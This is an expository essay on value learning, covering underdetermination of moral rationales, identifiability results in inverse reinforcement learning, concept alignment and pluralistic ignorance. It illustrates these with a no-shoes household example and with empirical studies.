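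This alone is not enough, as Baumann explains in another chapter, *Going Algorithmic*. Suppose Ana could break a promise so that Ben can keep two. If kept promises are equally valuable, Ana should break hers, but many non-consequentialists think that people should keep their own promises. Making Ana's promise more valuable than both of Ben's doesn't solve this, because Ben would then have to break his promises if that allowed Ana to keep hers. So the recipe ranks outcomes separately for each person. The outcome in which Ana keeps her promise is higher in her ranking, and the one in which Ben keeps his is higher in Ben's.

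Dreier and Douglas Portmore believe that some such recipe works for every plausible moral theory. Dietrich and List disagree because they don't count a theory as consequentialist if it has to refer to the person choosing. Even if we allow such references, the recipe doesn't cover the cake example, because what is polite depends on the other pieces and not on who takes one. Both sides agree that redescribing the options can make the example fit, but they dispute whether the result is still an informative consequentialist theory.

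### Is there anything left to disagree about?

Dreier argues that if two theories agree on all possible verdicts, they are one theory stated in two vocabularies. A theory's full set of verdicts is its extension, and the argument relies on what Dreier calls the Extensionality Thesis, which holds that "nothing but extension matters in a moral view".

Portmore, who doesn't share Dreier's conclusion, illustrates the idea with two people who measure the temperature of boiling water. One gets 100 degrees Celsius and the other gets 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and they have nothing to argue about. Dreier thinks that calling an outcome good mostly means that one should choose it. If so, a consequentialist who considers a broken promise a bad outcome adds nothing of substance to the claim that one shouldn't break promises.

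Portmore replies that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right". A Kantian theory can call an act right because it treats someone as an end, while a consequentialist counterpart would call the same act right because it has the best outcome. Even if the two descriptions fit exactly the same acts in every possible world, the theories give different reasons why those acts are right. Dietrich and List side with Portmore. They compare Dreier's view with instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that theories are tools for accommodating observations and that it matters little which of two theories we choose if both do this equally well.

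Dreier can answer by treating the explanation in the same way as the verdict, counting the disrespect shown to a person as part of the bad outcome. Andrew Schroeder, whom Baumann quotes, tests this on Frances Kamm's view that it is wrong to harm people in certain ways because people are inviolable. Inviolability is a status that nobody's actions can give or take away, so it isn't a consequence of anything. A consequentialist can count each violation as bad, but that is a different claim from Kamm's.

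Baumann mostly agrees with Portmore but doesn't consider Dreier refuted. Reversing the recipe strengthens the case against Dreier. A Kantian could copy all of utilitarianism's verdicts and then insist that treating people as ends means giving equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximizing total welfare. Dreier accepts that this Kantian and the utilitarian would not really disagree. This is harder to believe than the claim about promises, because here each gives the standard explanation of their own tradition.

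An anthropologist could distinguish two emic accounts, meaning people's own explanations of what they do, without resolving this dispute. Suppose people in one village explain a custom by respect for the dead, people in another explain it by fear of disease, and each village rejects the other's explanation. Their emic accounts differ even if the two villages would behave alike in every possible situation.

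### What a learner has to worry about

Permanent underdetermination is harmless if the learner only has to act. If two rationales permit the same options in every possible case, a learner that adopts the wrong one will never do anything the right one forbids. Transient underdetermination is dangerous because the learner may encounter a case in which the two rationales require different actions.

A learner can't tell from its data which kind it is facing. Two rationales may agree on every case its designers thought of and disagree on one they didn't. For example, politeness and the patchwork rule about the cake agree on all seven selections a host can offer from a big, a medium and a small piece. Suppose the host adds a fourth piece, bigger than the other three. A polite guest may take any piece except the new one. But when the big piece is on the table, the patchwork rule forbids only that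 piece, so a learner that followed it could take the new one.

Baumann finds the same difference between two ways of copying a moral theory. If the copy includes every feature that the original treats as relevant, and weighs them in the same way, it will give the same verdicts as the original in new cases, such as how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. But a copy that only lists the original's verdicts gives no verdict on cases that aren't on the list. Adding general duties helps, but whoever decides which duties outweigh which will have done so without the new case in mind.

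This is a good reason for a learner to represent properties and weights instead of storing verdicts. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) makes the same point about predicting people's choices. Because properties can occur in new combinations, a model built from them can make predictions for contexts that nobody has observed.

Those predictions are only as good as the choice of properties. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the color of the cup predicts this person's choices just as well, although it isn't the reason for them. Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property the relevant one, beyond its giving the right predictions. A learner that relied on cup color could predict wrongly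 once someone served the tea in a red cup. A designer who anticipated this could swap the cups and see whether the person's choices follow the drink or the color.

If two reasons require the same behavior in every situation, no record of permitted and forbidden acts can show which one people hold. This permanent underdetermination matters to a learner that has to tell people why they hold a norm, or justify its own actions to them in terms they would accept. Asking people for their reasons might help, although the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson found similar difficulties in interpreting speech. Programs that infer reward functions encounter both permanent underdetermination and a kind that further observation can resolve. Doubling every reward never changes which behavior is best, so no behavior can distinguish the doubled rewards from the originals. But two reward functions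 that fit the same record can also lead to different behavior when the surroundings change.

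## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover?

Many reward functions usually fit the same behavior, and researchers have worked out exactly which ones do under the common assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

### From rewards to behavior and back

IRL divides behavior into steps. At each step a person is in some *state*, such as standing in the hall with shoes on, and takes an *action*, such as unlacing them. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The person's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. With a long enough record, an observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state.

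The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on.

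If a program assumed that people always take the best action, a single slip could make it reject the correct rewards. Many programs therefore assume only that people choose better actions with higher probability. The usual formula is the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large β they almost always choose the best action. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the differences in Q between actions. With two actions and β = 1, a person takes the better one 73% of the time if its Q is 1 higher, and 95% of the time if its Q is 3 higher. People also make mistakes that don't follow this rule.

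### The shoes in numbers

The invented no-shoes household makes a simple test case because each visitor chooses only once. Suppose visitors share the household's norm and β = 1. Taking shoes off is worth 0. Keeping them on is worth 1 for convenience, minus a weight for disrespect and, if the shoes are dirty, minus a weight for dirt.

Suppose also that 95% of visitors in dirty shoes take them off. (A record without any exceptions would push the estimated weights up without limit.) The softmax rule then gives

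0.95 = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − dirt − disrespect))

so the two weights add up to 1 + ln 19, or about 3.94. The record determines the sum but not how to divide it:

| Weight on dirt | Weight on disrespect | Dirty shoes taken off | Clean shoes taken off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.94 | 0 | 95% | 27% |
| 1.97 | 1.97 | 95% | 73% |
| 0 | 3.94 | 95% | 95% |

Observing another thousand visitors in dirty shoes would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it wouldn't show how the weight is divided between dirt and disrespect. Observing a few visitors in clean shoes would be far more useful. If the first four all take their shoes off, that result is about 150 times as likely if all the weight is on disrespect as if it is all on dirt. If two visitors both keep their shoes on, that result is over 200 times as likely if all the weight is on dirt as if it is all on disrespect.

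Mixed motives take longer to detect. Four visitors in a row taking off clean shoes is only about 3 times as likely if the motive is pure disrespect as if it is an even split between disrespect and dirt. For ten in a row, it is about 15 times as likely. With enough visitors in clean shoes, the observer can calculate the weight on disrespect as 1 + ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who take them off. Subtracting that weight from 3.94 gives the weight on dirt.

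These numbers depend on β being 1. If visitors chose more reliably, with β = 2, the same 95% would mean the weights add up to only 2.47. With all the weight on dirt, the prediction for clean shoes would be 12% instead of 27%.

### What behavior leaves open

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are better, so behavior can't reveal that amount. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as background reward that people get whatever they do.

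They also point out that a reward function that is the same everywhere fits any behavior, because every action is then equally good. This is a problem for programs built on the assumption that people always take a best action. Under the softmax rule, someone with constant rewards would choose at random, so constant rewards don't fit a visitor who takes off dirty shoes 95% of the time.

The effect of rescaling rewards also depends on how people are assumed to choose. If they always take the best action, doubling every reward doesn't change their behavior. Under the softmax rule, doubling makes them more consistent, and the share of visitors who take the best action rises from 95% to 99.7%. Halving β at the same time returns it to 95%. If β is unknown, a program can't distinguish people with stronger reasons from people who make fewer mistakes.

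Potential shaping is less obvious. Andrew Ng and two colleagues described it in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the rewards as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A person gains the potential of each new state on arrival and loses it on leaving. Over a long series of steps, these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the person can't change.

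For a two-state example, suppose that a visitor's shoes are either on or off in each minute of a visit, and that γ = 0.9. Every minute that ends with the shoes off is worth 1, and taking them off costs 5 in effort. Now give "shoes off" a potential of 10 and "shoes on" a potential of 0:

| What happens in a minute | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoes stay on | 0 | 0 |
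| Shoes come off | −4 | 5 |
| Shoes stay off | 1 | 0 |
| Shoes go back on | 0 | −10 |

The original rewards are given for each minute the visitor keeps shoes off the floor. After shaping, the reward is for the gesture of taking them off: doing so gives 5 at once, leaving them off gives nothing more, and putting them back on gives −10. A visitor who takes them off immediately and leaves them off gets a total of −4 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 5 under the original rewards, and 5 + 0 + 0 + … = 5 after shaping. Shaping also leaves the difference in value between any two actions in the same state unchanged, so the softmax rule predicts the same behavior under both sets of rewards.

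We can read γ as the chance that the visit continues for another minute. At 0.9 the average visit lasts ten minutes, and at 0.5 it lasts two. On the shorter visits a shoeless floor is worth only 2 in total, which doesn't justify 5 in effort, so a visitor who cares about the floor should keep their shoes on. The gesture is still worth 5, so a visitor who cares about the gesture should take them off. A learner that had seen only long visits could not predict whether a courier, who stays only briefly, would take off their shoes.

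### Watching people in more than one environment

Amin and Singh treat the constant and the scale as notation, like a choice between dollars and cents. They attribute the remaining uncertainty to too few experiments. In one of their examples, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or y, a square along the way, is slightly rewarding too. If the experimenter moves the walls, the person's new route can show that y is rewarding. In another maze, the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

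Their main theorem applies to an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. The number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

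The conditions are strict. The person must always act optimally, and the experimenter must see what they would do in every state. Rewards must depend only on the state the person arrives in, and they can't be the same in every state. The household that values the gesture of taking off shoes doesn't meet these conditions, because its reward depends on the change from "on" to "off". To represent this reward, a designer would have to think of adding a state such as "has just taken off shoes".

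Most experimenters can't change the environment so freely. When the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh give a method that always picks the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. It eliminates nearly as many as the best possible plan, with only somewhat more experiments, but if no environment in the set separates two reward functions, both remain. In a simulation, one of 100 squares was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

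In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same private values to many different tasks. For example, a driver who wants to park also wants to be courteous to other drivers. The learner knows the reward for parking but not for courtesy, so it might park neatly but box in the car behind.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can attach a known bonus or penalty to staying in a state and vary it until the person prefers to leave for a reference state. Someone who stays despite a penalty of 0.3 but leaves at 0.4 must value the state 0.3 to 0.4 more than the reference. One task can test all the states at once, so the number of demonstrations needed to estimate their values to within ε grows as log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on how many states there are. The known bonuses and penalties also set the unit of measurement, so only the constant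 added to every state's value remains undetermined.

If the learner can't choose its tasks, the theorem guarantees less. The learner makes a mistake when its plan is worse than the person's by more than ε, and the person then demonstrates the right behavior. The learner will make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, but it may never find out the person's values. If the same task comes up every day, as it does for a learner that only ever meets visitors in dirty shoes, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning anything more about the reasons for it.

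Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a close relative of the softmax rule, in which people value keeping their choices varied as well as collecting reward, so they need not always act optimally. They show that when rewards depend on the state and the action, for any assignment of long-run values to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The shoe example has two states with two actions each, so four rewards are unknown. The policy supplies only two independent probabilities, which leaves two numbers free.

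According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods in effect settle this by assuming that the person is shortsighted and doesn't care which state comes next. In the shoe example, such a method would favor the gesture over the shoeless floor as the person's reason, because it attributes everything to immediate reward.

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two people who have the same rewards but different discount factors, or whose actions have different effects. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards are then determined up to a constant, provided that the two situations are "value-distinguishing". For discount factors γ and γ̃, transition probabilities T and T̃, and functions w and w̃ that assign a number to each state, this means that the equations

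w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every state s and action a,

hold only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. In other words, no shaping of the rewards can go unnoticed in both situations. Long and short visits to the household pass this test, so an observer who knew both policies and both discount factors exactly could tell the gesture from the shoeless floor. If the situations are almost alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards.

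### Taking a learned reward somewhere new

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what a learner can safely do with data from only one environment. For the softmax rule with a known β, they prove that behavior determines the rewards except for potential shaping and one other change, which shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behavior rank every policy in the same order.

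The guarantee no longer holds if actions have different effects in the new environment or if the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If their values match in the other directions, the two functions are equivalent on the slippery grid. Once the floor is dry, people move exactly where they intend, so the first function rewards going right and the second penalizes it.

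Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can fit the same data and still differ by 1, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, in a new environment, however slight the change. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, whose observer has data from both environments. Skalse and Abate's result is also a worst case. A learner that prefers simple reward functions might do much better if people's actual rewards are simple and the very different reward functions that fit the same data are more complicated.

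A learner can also go wrong by having the wrong model of how people choose. A mistaken β does little harm, since it only rescales the rewards. If the aim is just to find the best policy, a learner that assumes the softmax rule can tolerate any pattern of errors in which people still choose the best action most often and every other action sometimes. But with even a small mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions, the learner is no longer guaranteed to find that policy. This is a problem because researchers in reinforcement learning often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and people's own discount factors can't be observed directly.

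### Learning to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to learn how generous two groups of people were in a video game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino players to share more.

In a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, two chefs had 60 seconds to make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup took three onions and earned its chef 10 points. The chef on the right had to walk much farther for onions, and the chef on the left could help by placing one on a square between the two halves. Helping took time that the left chef could have used to make soup. Participants played the left chef and didn't know that the right chef was a computer program, which called for help whenever it passed the square empty-handed.

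In the first round, on the easier side, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. Everyone then played a round on the harder side, where half of them got help. Players who had received help shared about twice as much in the last round, back on the easier side, as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed.

The difference between the groups may not be entirely cultural. Women made up 78% of the White players but 52% of the Latino players, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning also influenced behavior.

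The researchers trained a separate IRL program on each group's first round, using 2,958 short paths in total. Each path began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the shared square. Only 476 ended in sharing. The programs represented the game by features the researchers had chosen, such as the chef's position, whether there were onions in the pot, and whether the other chef was holding an onion. Both programs assigned value to onions in the player's own pot. The program trained on Latino players assigned more value than the other program did to onions on the shared square and to the other chef having an onion.

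It also put a higher relative value on sharing in six new kitchens, without further training. The human players had used only the original kitchen, so this result compares the two programs only with each other. The new kitchens varied how many steps it took to share an onion, which tests how a program weighs generosity against effort, but they didn't vary the reasons someone might have for sharing.

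In the last test, at each of 100 steps, the programs either kept their money or gave one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had random expenses, and the program's occasional income was much larger than the other agent's. To apply what the programs had learned about onions, the researchers rewrote two features by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", with a value of 1. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", with a value of 0.27 for the program trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players. The program with the higher value donated more often.

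The researchers in effect chose a rationale when they rewrote the features this way, because the game data fit at least one other. With their features, the program gave weight to whether the other agent had any money. They could instead have generalized the onion on the shared square, which the Latino-trained program had also valued more, to something like "I have offered the resource". The program would then have put value on giving even to an agent with plenty of money.

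Oliveira and colleagues didn't measure players' beliefs or intentions, and they say so. Players might have shared for any of these reasons, and a different kind of round could help test each of them:

| Why share an onion? | A round that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| The other chef should do well | The other chef's pot is full, so another onion is useless |
| The kitchen is unfair | Both chefs have equally short walks |
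| Someone asked for help | The other chef never calls |
| Help may be returned later | Players know that the other chef can never help them |
| The game seems to expect it | The shared square has another obvious use |

In the round on the harder side, everyone learned how long the walk was, but only those who had received help became more generous. So knowing about the unfairness was probably not enough to make people share more. The change could come from gratitude or from the impression that sharing is what people do in this game.

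These reasons have different implications for the donation task. The poorer agent never asks for anything, so someone who shared onions only in answer to a call would have no reason to donate. Someone who objected to the unfair kitchen might well object to the unequal incomes. Oliveira and colleagues had no data on how people would behave in this task, and they suggest testing whether the two groups differ as the programs predict. Players received a flat payment of $2, so generosity reduced their points but not their pay.

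### Whose concepts are the features?

Even when the recovery theorems hold, a learner can at best find the right reward for each state or action that a designer has defined. People's reasons also depend on which properties they notice and consider relevant. Suppose the no-shoes household only wants to protect its soft pine floor, and the learner's features include dirt and disrespect but not hard soles. If every recorded visitor wore hard soles, 95% would take off their shoes, clean or dirty. The learner would put all 3.94 of its weight on disrespect and match the recorded behavior perfectly.

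Then someone arrives in clean sneakers with soft soles. The learner predicts a 95% chance that this visitor will take them off, but the chance is 27% for visitors who care only about the floor. The learner's explanation was never an emic account, however well it predicted behavior, because the household would have rejected it even before the sneakers arrived. Nobody there thinks shoes are disrespectful.

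A learner can also have the right features but misjudge how people understand them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes that everyone knows might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle. In another example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realize is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard IRL program that models the building as unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

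Their remedy is to infer both what people want and how they understand the situation. Instead of asking only which rewards R make the observed path ζ likely, the program considers every combination of rewards with a simplified picture T̃ of how the world works:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Alice's one trip to the restaurant fits two explanations. She may prefer fast food and know about the door, or she may prefer the bakery and not know about the door. Which explanation the program rates as more probable after that trip depends on the prior probability of each, P(R, T̃), and further trips can change the result.

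Rane and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Some obstacles had passable notches. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred the pink goal but mistook the notches for solid wall, so it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The standard program confidently assigned yellow the higher value. The program that also accounted for what the walker understood correctly identified its preference for pink.

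People are also good at this. Of 100 volunteers shown the same paths, 70% recognized that the walker in the hardest case preferred pink, and 98% or 99% got the preference right in each of the other three cases. The volunteers' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that considered the walker's understanding and at 0.76 with those of the standard program. These correlations are rough because there were only four cases.

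Considering people's concepts also gives a program more ways to explain the same behavior, so it needs more varied evidence to choose between them. The program still needs to have the right concepts available. The program used with the mazes could infer that a walker had overlooked the notches only because the researchers had built in that possibility.

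## What if people conform without agreeing, or act against their own reasons?

A guest may think the no-shoes custom is silly but take off their shoes anyway to avoid offending the host. Another may agree that shoes bring in dirt but keep them on out of habit. An observer would credit the first guest with a reason they don't hold and miss the reason the second guest holds. IRL can narrow down people's rewards only if it assumes that they act well by their own standards, or depart from those standards in some specified way. Without that assumption, even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation does not determine their goals.

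### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the source of a person's behavior into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns those wants into actions, and it includes the person's skill, biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. If π is the person's policy, a planner and a reward fit the behavior when

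p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's policy π perfectly, so watching for longer can't help. The observer still has to work out both the reward function R and the planner p, which turns rewards into behavior. They prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Amin and Singh's experimenter could learn a person's rewards by moving the walls of a maze, but only because that person always took the best route. If the person might be irrational in any way, their routes would be compatible with any goal, however the experimenter moved the walls.

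Three of the pairs that always fit are especially easy to construct. Here they are for a visitor who takes off their shoes at every door:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the visitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and takes off their shoes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the visitor actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
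| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the visitor actually does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always picks the worst option |

These explanations are absurd, but two opposite goals can also both be sensible explanations of the same behavior. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and think she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which goal she has,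 but only to an observer who assumes she is trying to get what she wants.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

The usual way to get rid of absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them, which is called their Kolmogorov complexity. The absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

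1. Take the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward that fit the behavior.
2. Add a few lines that apply the planner to the reward. The program now outputs the person's policy.
3. Add a few more lines that turn the policy into one of the pairs in the table. For example, "give 1 for whatever this policy does and 0 for anything else" is a short instruction.

If the program in the first step had a million characters and the added lines had 500, each absurd pair would need at most 1,000,500 characters.

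Reversing a sensible explanation adds even less complexity. Suppose a visitor wants a clean floor and acts accordingly. Someone who wants a dirty floor, but always does what they would do if they wanted a clean one, behaves identically. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward.

This argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express the few operations in these steps briefly. Ordinary programming languages can, but nobody has found a generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. They also consider penalizing programs that run slowly. This penalty doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer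 to run than the policy itself, and it doesn't rule out the other two if planners may read the reward's source code.

The proofs show that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated. They point out that a sensible account has to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the behavior already contains this complexity, so any program that reproduces the behavior has to encode it. The shortest way to describe what people do might be to describe what they want and how they pursue it. In that case the sensible pair could be the simplest, though perhaps by only a few characters, and its reversed counterpart would be almost as simple.

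The result in Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* also concerns only one measure of simplicity. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of the piece, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine learning programs favor simple models, although he expects those to fail too.

### How people manage it

People judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to programs, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as rational and which goals are likely.

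One candidate assumption is that people's expressions of regret are sincere. In the essay *Normative assumptions*, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. If the regret is sincere, this person wanted the sword. They could still be hopelessly irrational, wanting the sword, intending to lie about it, and failing. It would help to see whether they also try to get the sword when they can influence the outcome. The assumption has exceptions, since someone thanking a beloved relative for a phone may hide their disappointment. An observer needs to know when people are being polite, which again requires assumptions about them.

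Readers of Armstrong's essay objected that such assumptions are easy to find. One pointed out that people who pick up a kitchen knife make a sandwich rather than stab themselves, which rules out the reversed goals. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd goal is easy to exclude, but argued that there are so many others that excluding them all would amount to writing down the right answer by hand. Another reader observed that markets and relationships work because people can read each other's intentions. The reply was that this works "only across small inferential gaps", because people mostly deal with others who resemble them.

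Harris was an outsider in Brazil when he wrongly assumed that children who wore one shoe to school preferred it that way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. A program that uses its designers' assumptions about rationality could misread an unfamiliar group even if those assumptions work well for the designers' own group.

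Some assumptions probably hold almost everywhere, such as that people don't usually want to injure themselves. These assumptions rule out the explanation that the visitor hates everything they do, but they don't help identify the household's reason for its no-shoes rule, since all the candidate reasons are sensible.

### Estimating goals and mistakes together

Researchers have responded by making a specific assumption about how people plan and estimating the rest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) state that inferring a reward requires an assumption about planning. They assume that people look only some steps ahead and that how far they look depends on the situation, whereas standard programs are built on the assumption that people consider the entire future. Their program learns one reward function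 together with these planning depths.

The researchers tested the program on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In episodes not used for training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard program. The reward it learned was consistent with the standard program's, so the improvement seems to come mainly from a better description of how people plan. Data can therefore favor one kind of planner over another once researchers have limited the choice to a few plausible kinds. But better predictions can't justify limiting the choice to those kinds, because the indifferent planner with zero reward would predict every action perfectly.

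*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) inferred biases from behavior when the goals were already known, rather than inferring the goals. Its simulated drivers wanted to reach a destination without hitting traffic cones or parked cars, but some tended to ignore cones, parked cars or patches of ice. An observer who assumed full attention could mistake this for indifference. Using the behavior of 1,000 simulated drivers, the program estimated the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars, which had more serious potential consequences. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times as large as for hitting a cone, so even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually paid attention to them.

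Researchers can also intervene to reduce mistakes instead of modeling them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrate a task without guidance, then again after someone directs their attention to features that their first attempts left unclear. The program treats the later demonstrations as more reliable evidence about those features. This assumes that the reminder brings out what people already care about, but they may only be doing what they think they were asked to do.

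*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a program that learns from examples pairing behavior with the reward behind it, without a model of human error. The program can then interpret gestures, which signal a goal without helping to achieve it. But someone has to supply the rewards for the training examples, and for a norm that requires already knowing why some people follow it.

### When most people privately disagree

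All these programs look for errors in how individuals pursue their goals. People who plan well can also mislead an observer because they are wrong about one another. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. They then keep quiet or conform, which reinforces everyone else's mistaken belief. The term goes back to a 1931 book by Daniel Katz, Floyd Allport and a colleague. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

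Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied what men thought about women working outside the home in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked. In 2017 the researchers gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Answering anonymously, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many others in their group agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low, even though they knew roughly half of the others in their group.

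The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing up his wife for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who hadn't seen the true figure, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who had. The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Among them, 21.4% chose the service without the information and 33.5% chose it with the information.

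Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone:

| Since the experiment, the wife had ... | Not informed | Informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Working outside the home at the time of the call | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment is small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Of those who received no information, 18% chose the mall job. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who were told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

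The men might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in the national survey a list of statements, including the one about women, and asked only how many they agreed with. Other men got the same list without that statement. The difference between the two groups' averages put support at 80%, almost the same as when the researchers asked directly.

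### What a record of behavior would have shown

In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife who worked outside the home. A program that learned from this behavior would infer that the men strongly preferred their wives not to, and would probably attribute the preference to a belief that women belong at home, even though most of the men rejected that belief.

In an appendix, Bursztyn and colleagues describe how this can happen using a simple model. A man gains y from his wife's income, and a measures how much he cares about others' approval. He believes that a share q of men support women working outside the home. Acting against his own opinion has a cost, which varies between men from 0 to 1. If q is below (a − y)/2a, all opponents and some supporters keep their wives at home. With a = 1 and y = 0.2, this threshold is 40%, and the model allows two very different societies to look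 the same:

| | Few supporters, who know it | Many supporters, who don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men who support women working outside the home | 39% | 87% |
| Support that men expect from others | 40% | 10% |
| Wives who work outside the home | 39% | 39% |
| The same, after everyone learns the true level of support | 38% | At least 87% |

A program given only the number of wives who worked could not determine which society it was observing. If it attributed the behavior to personal conviction, it would predict that a survey result changes nothing, which would be badly wrong in the second society. In Riyadh, it would have predicted the same sign-up rate in both halves of the sample and missed the increase from 23.5% to 32.0%.

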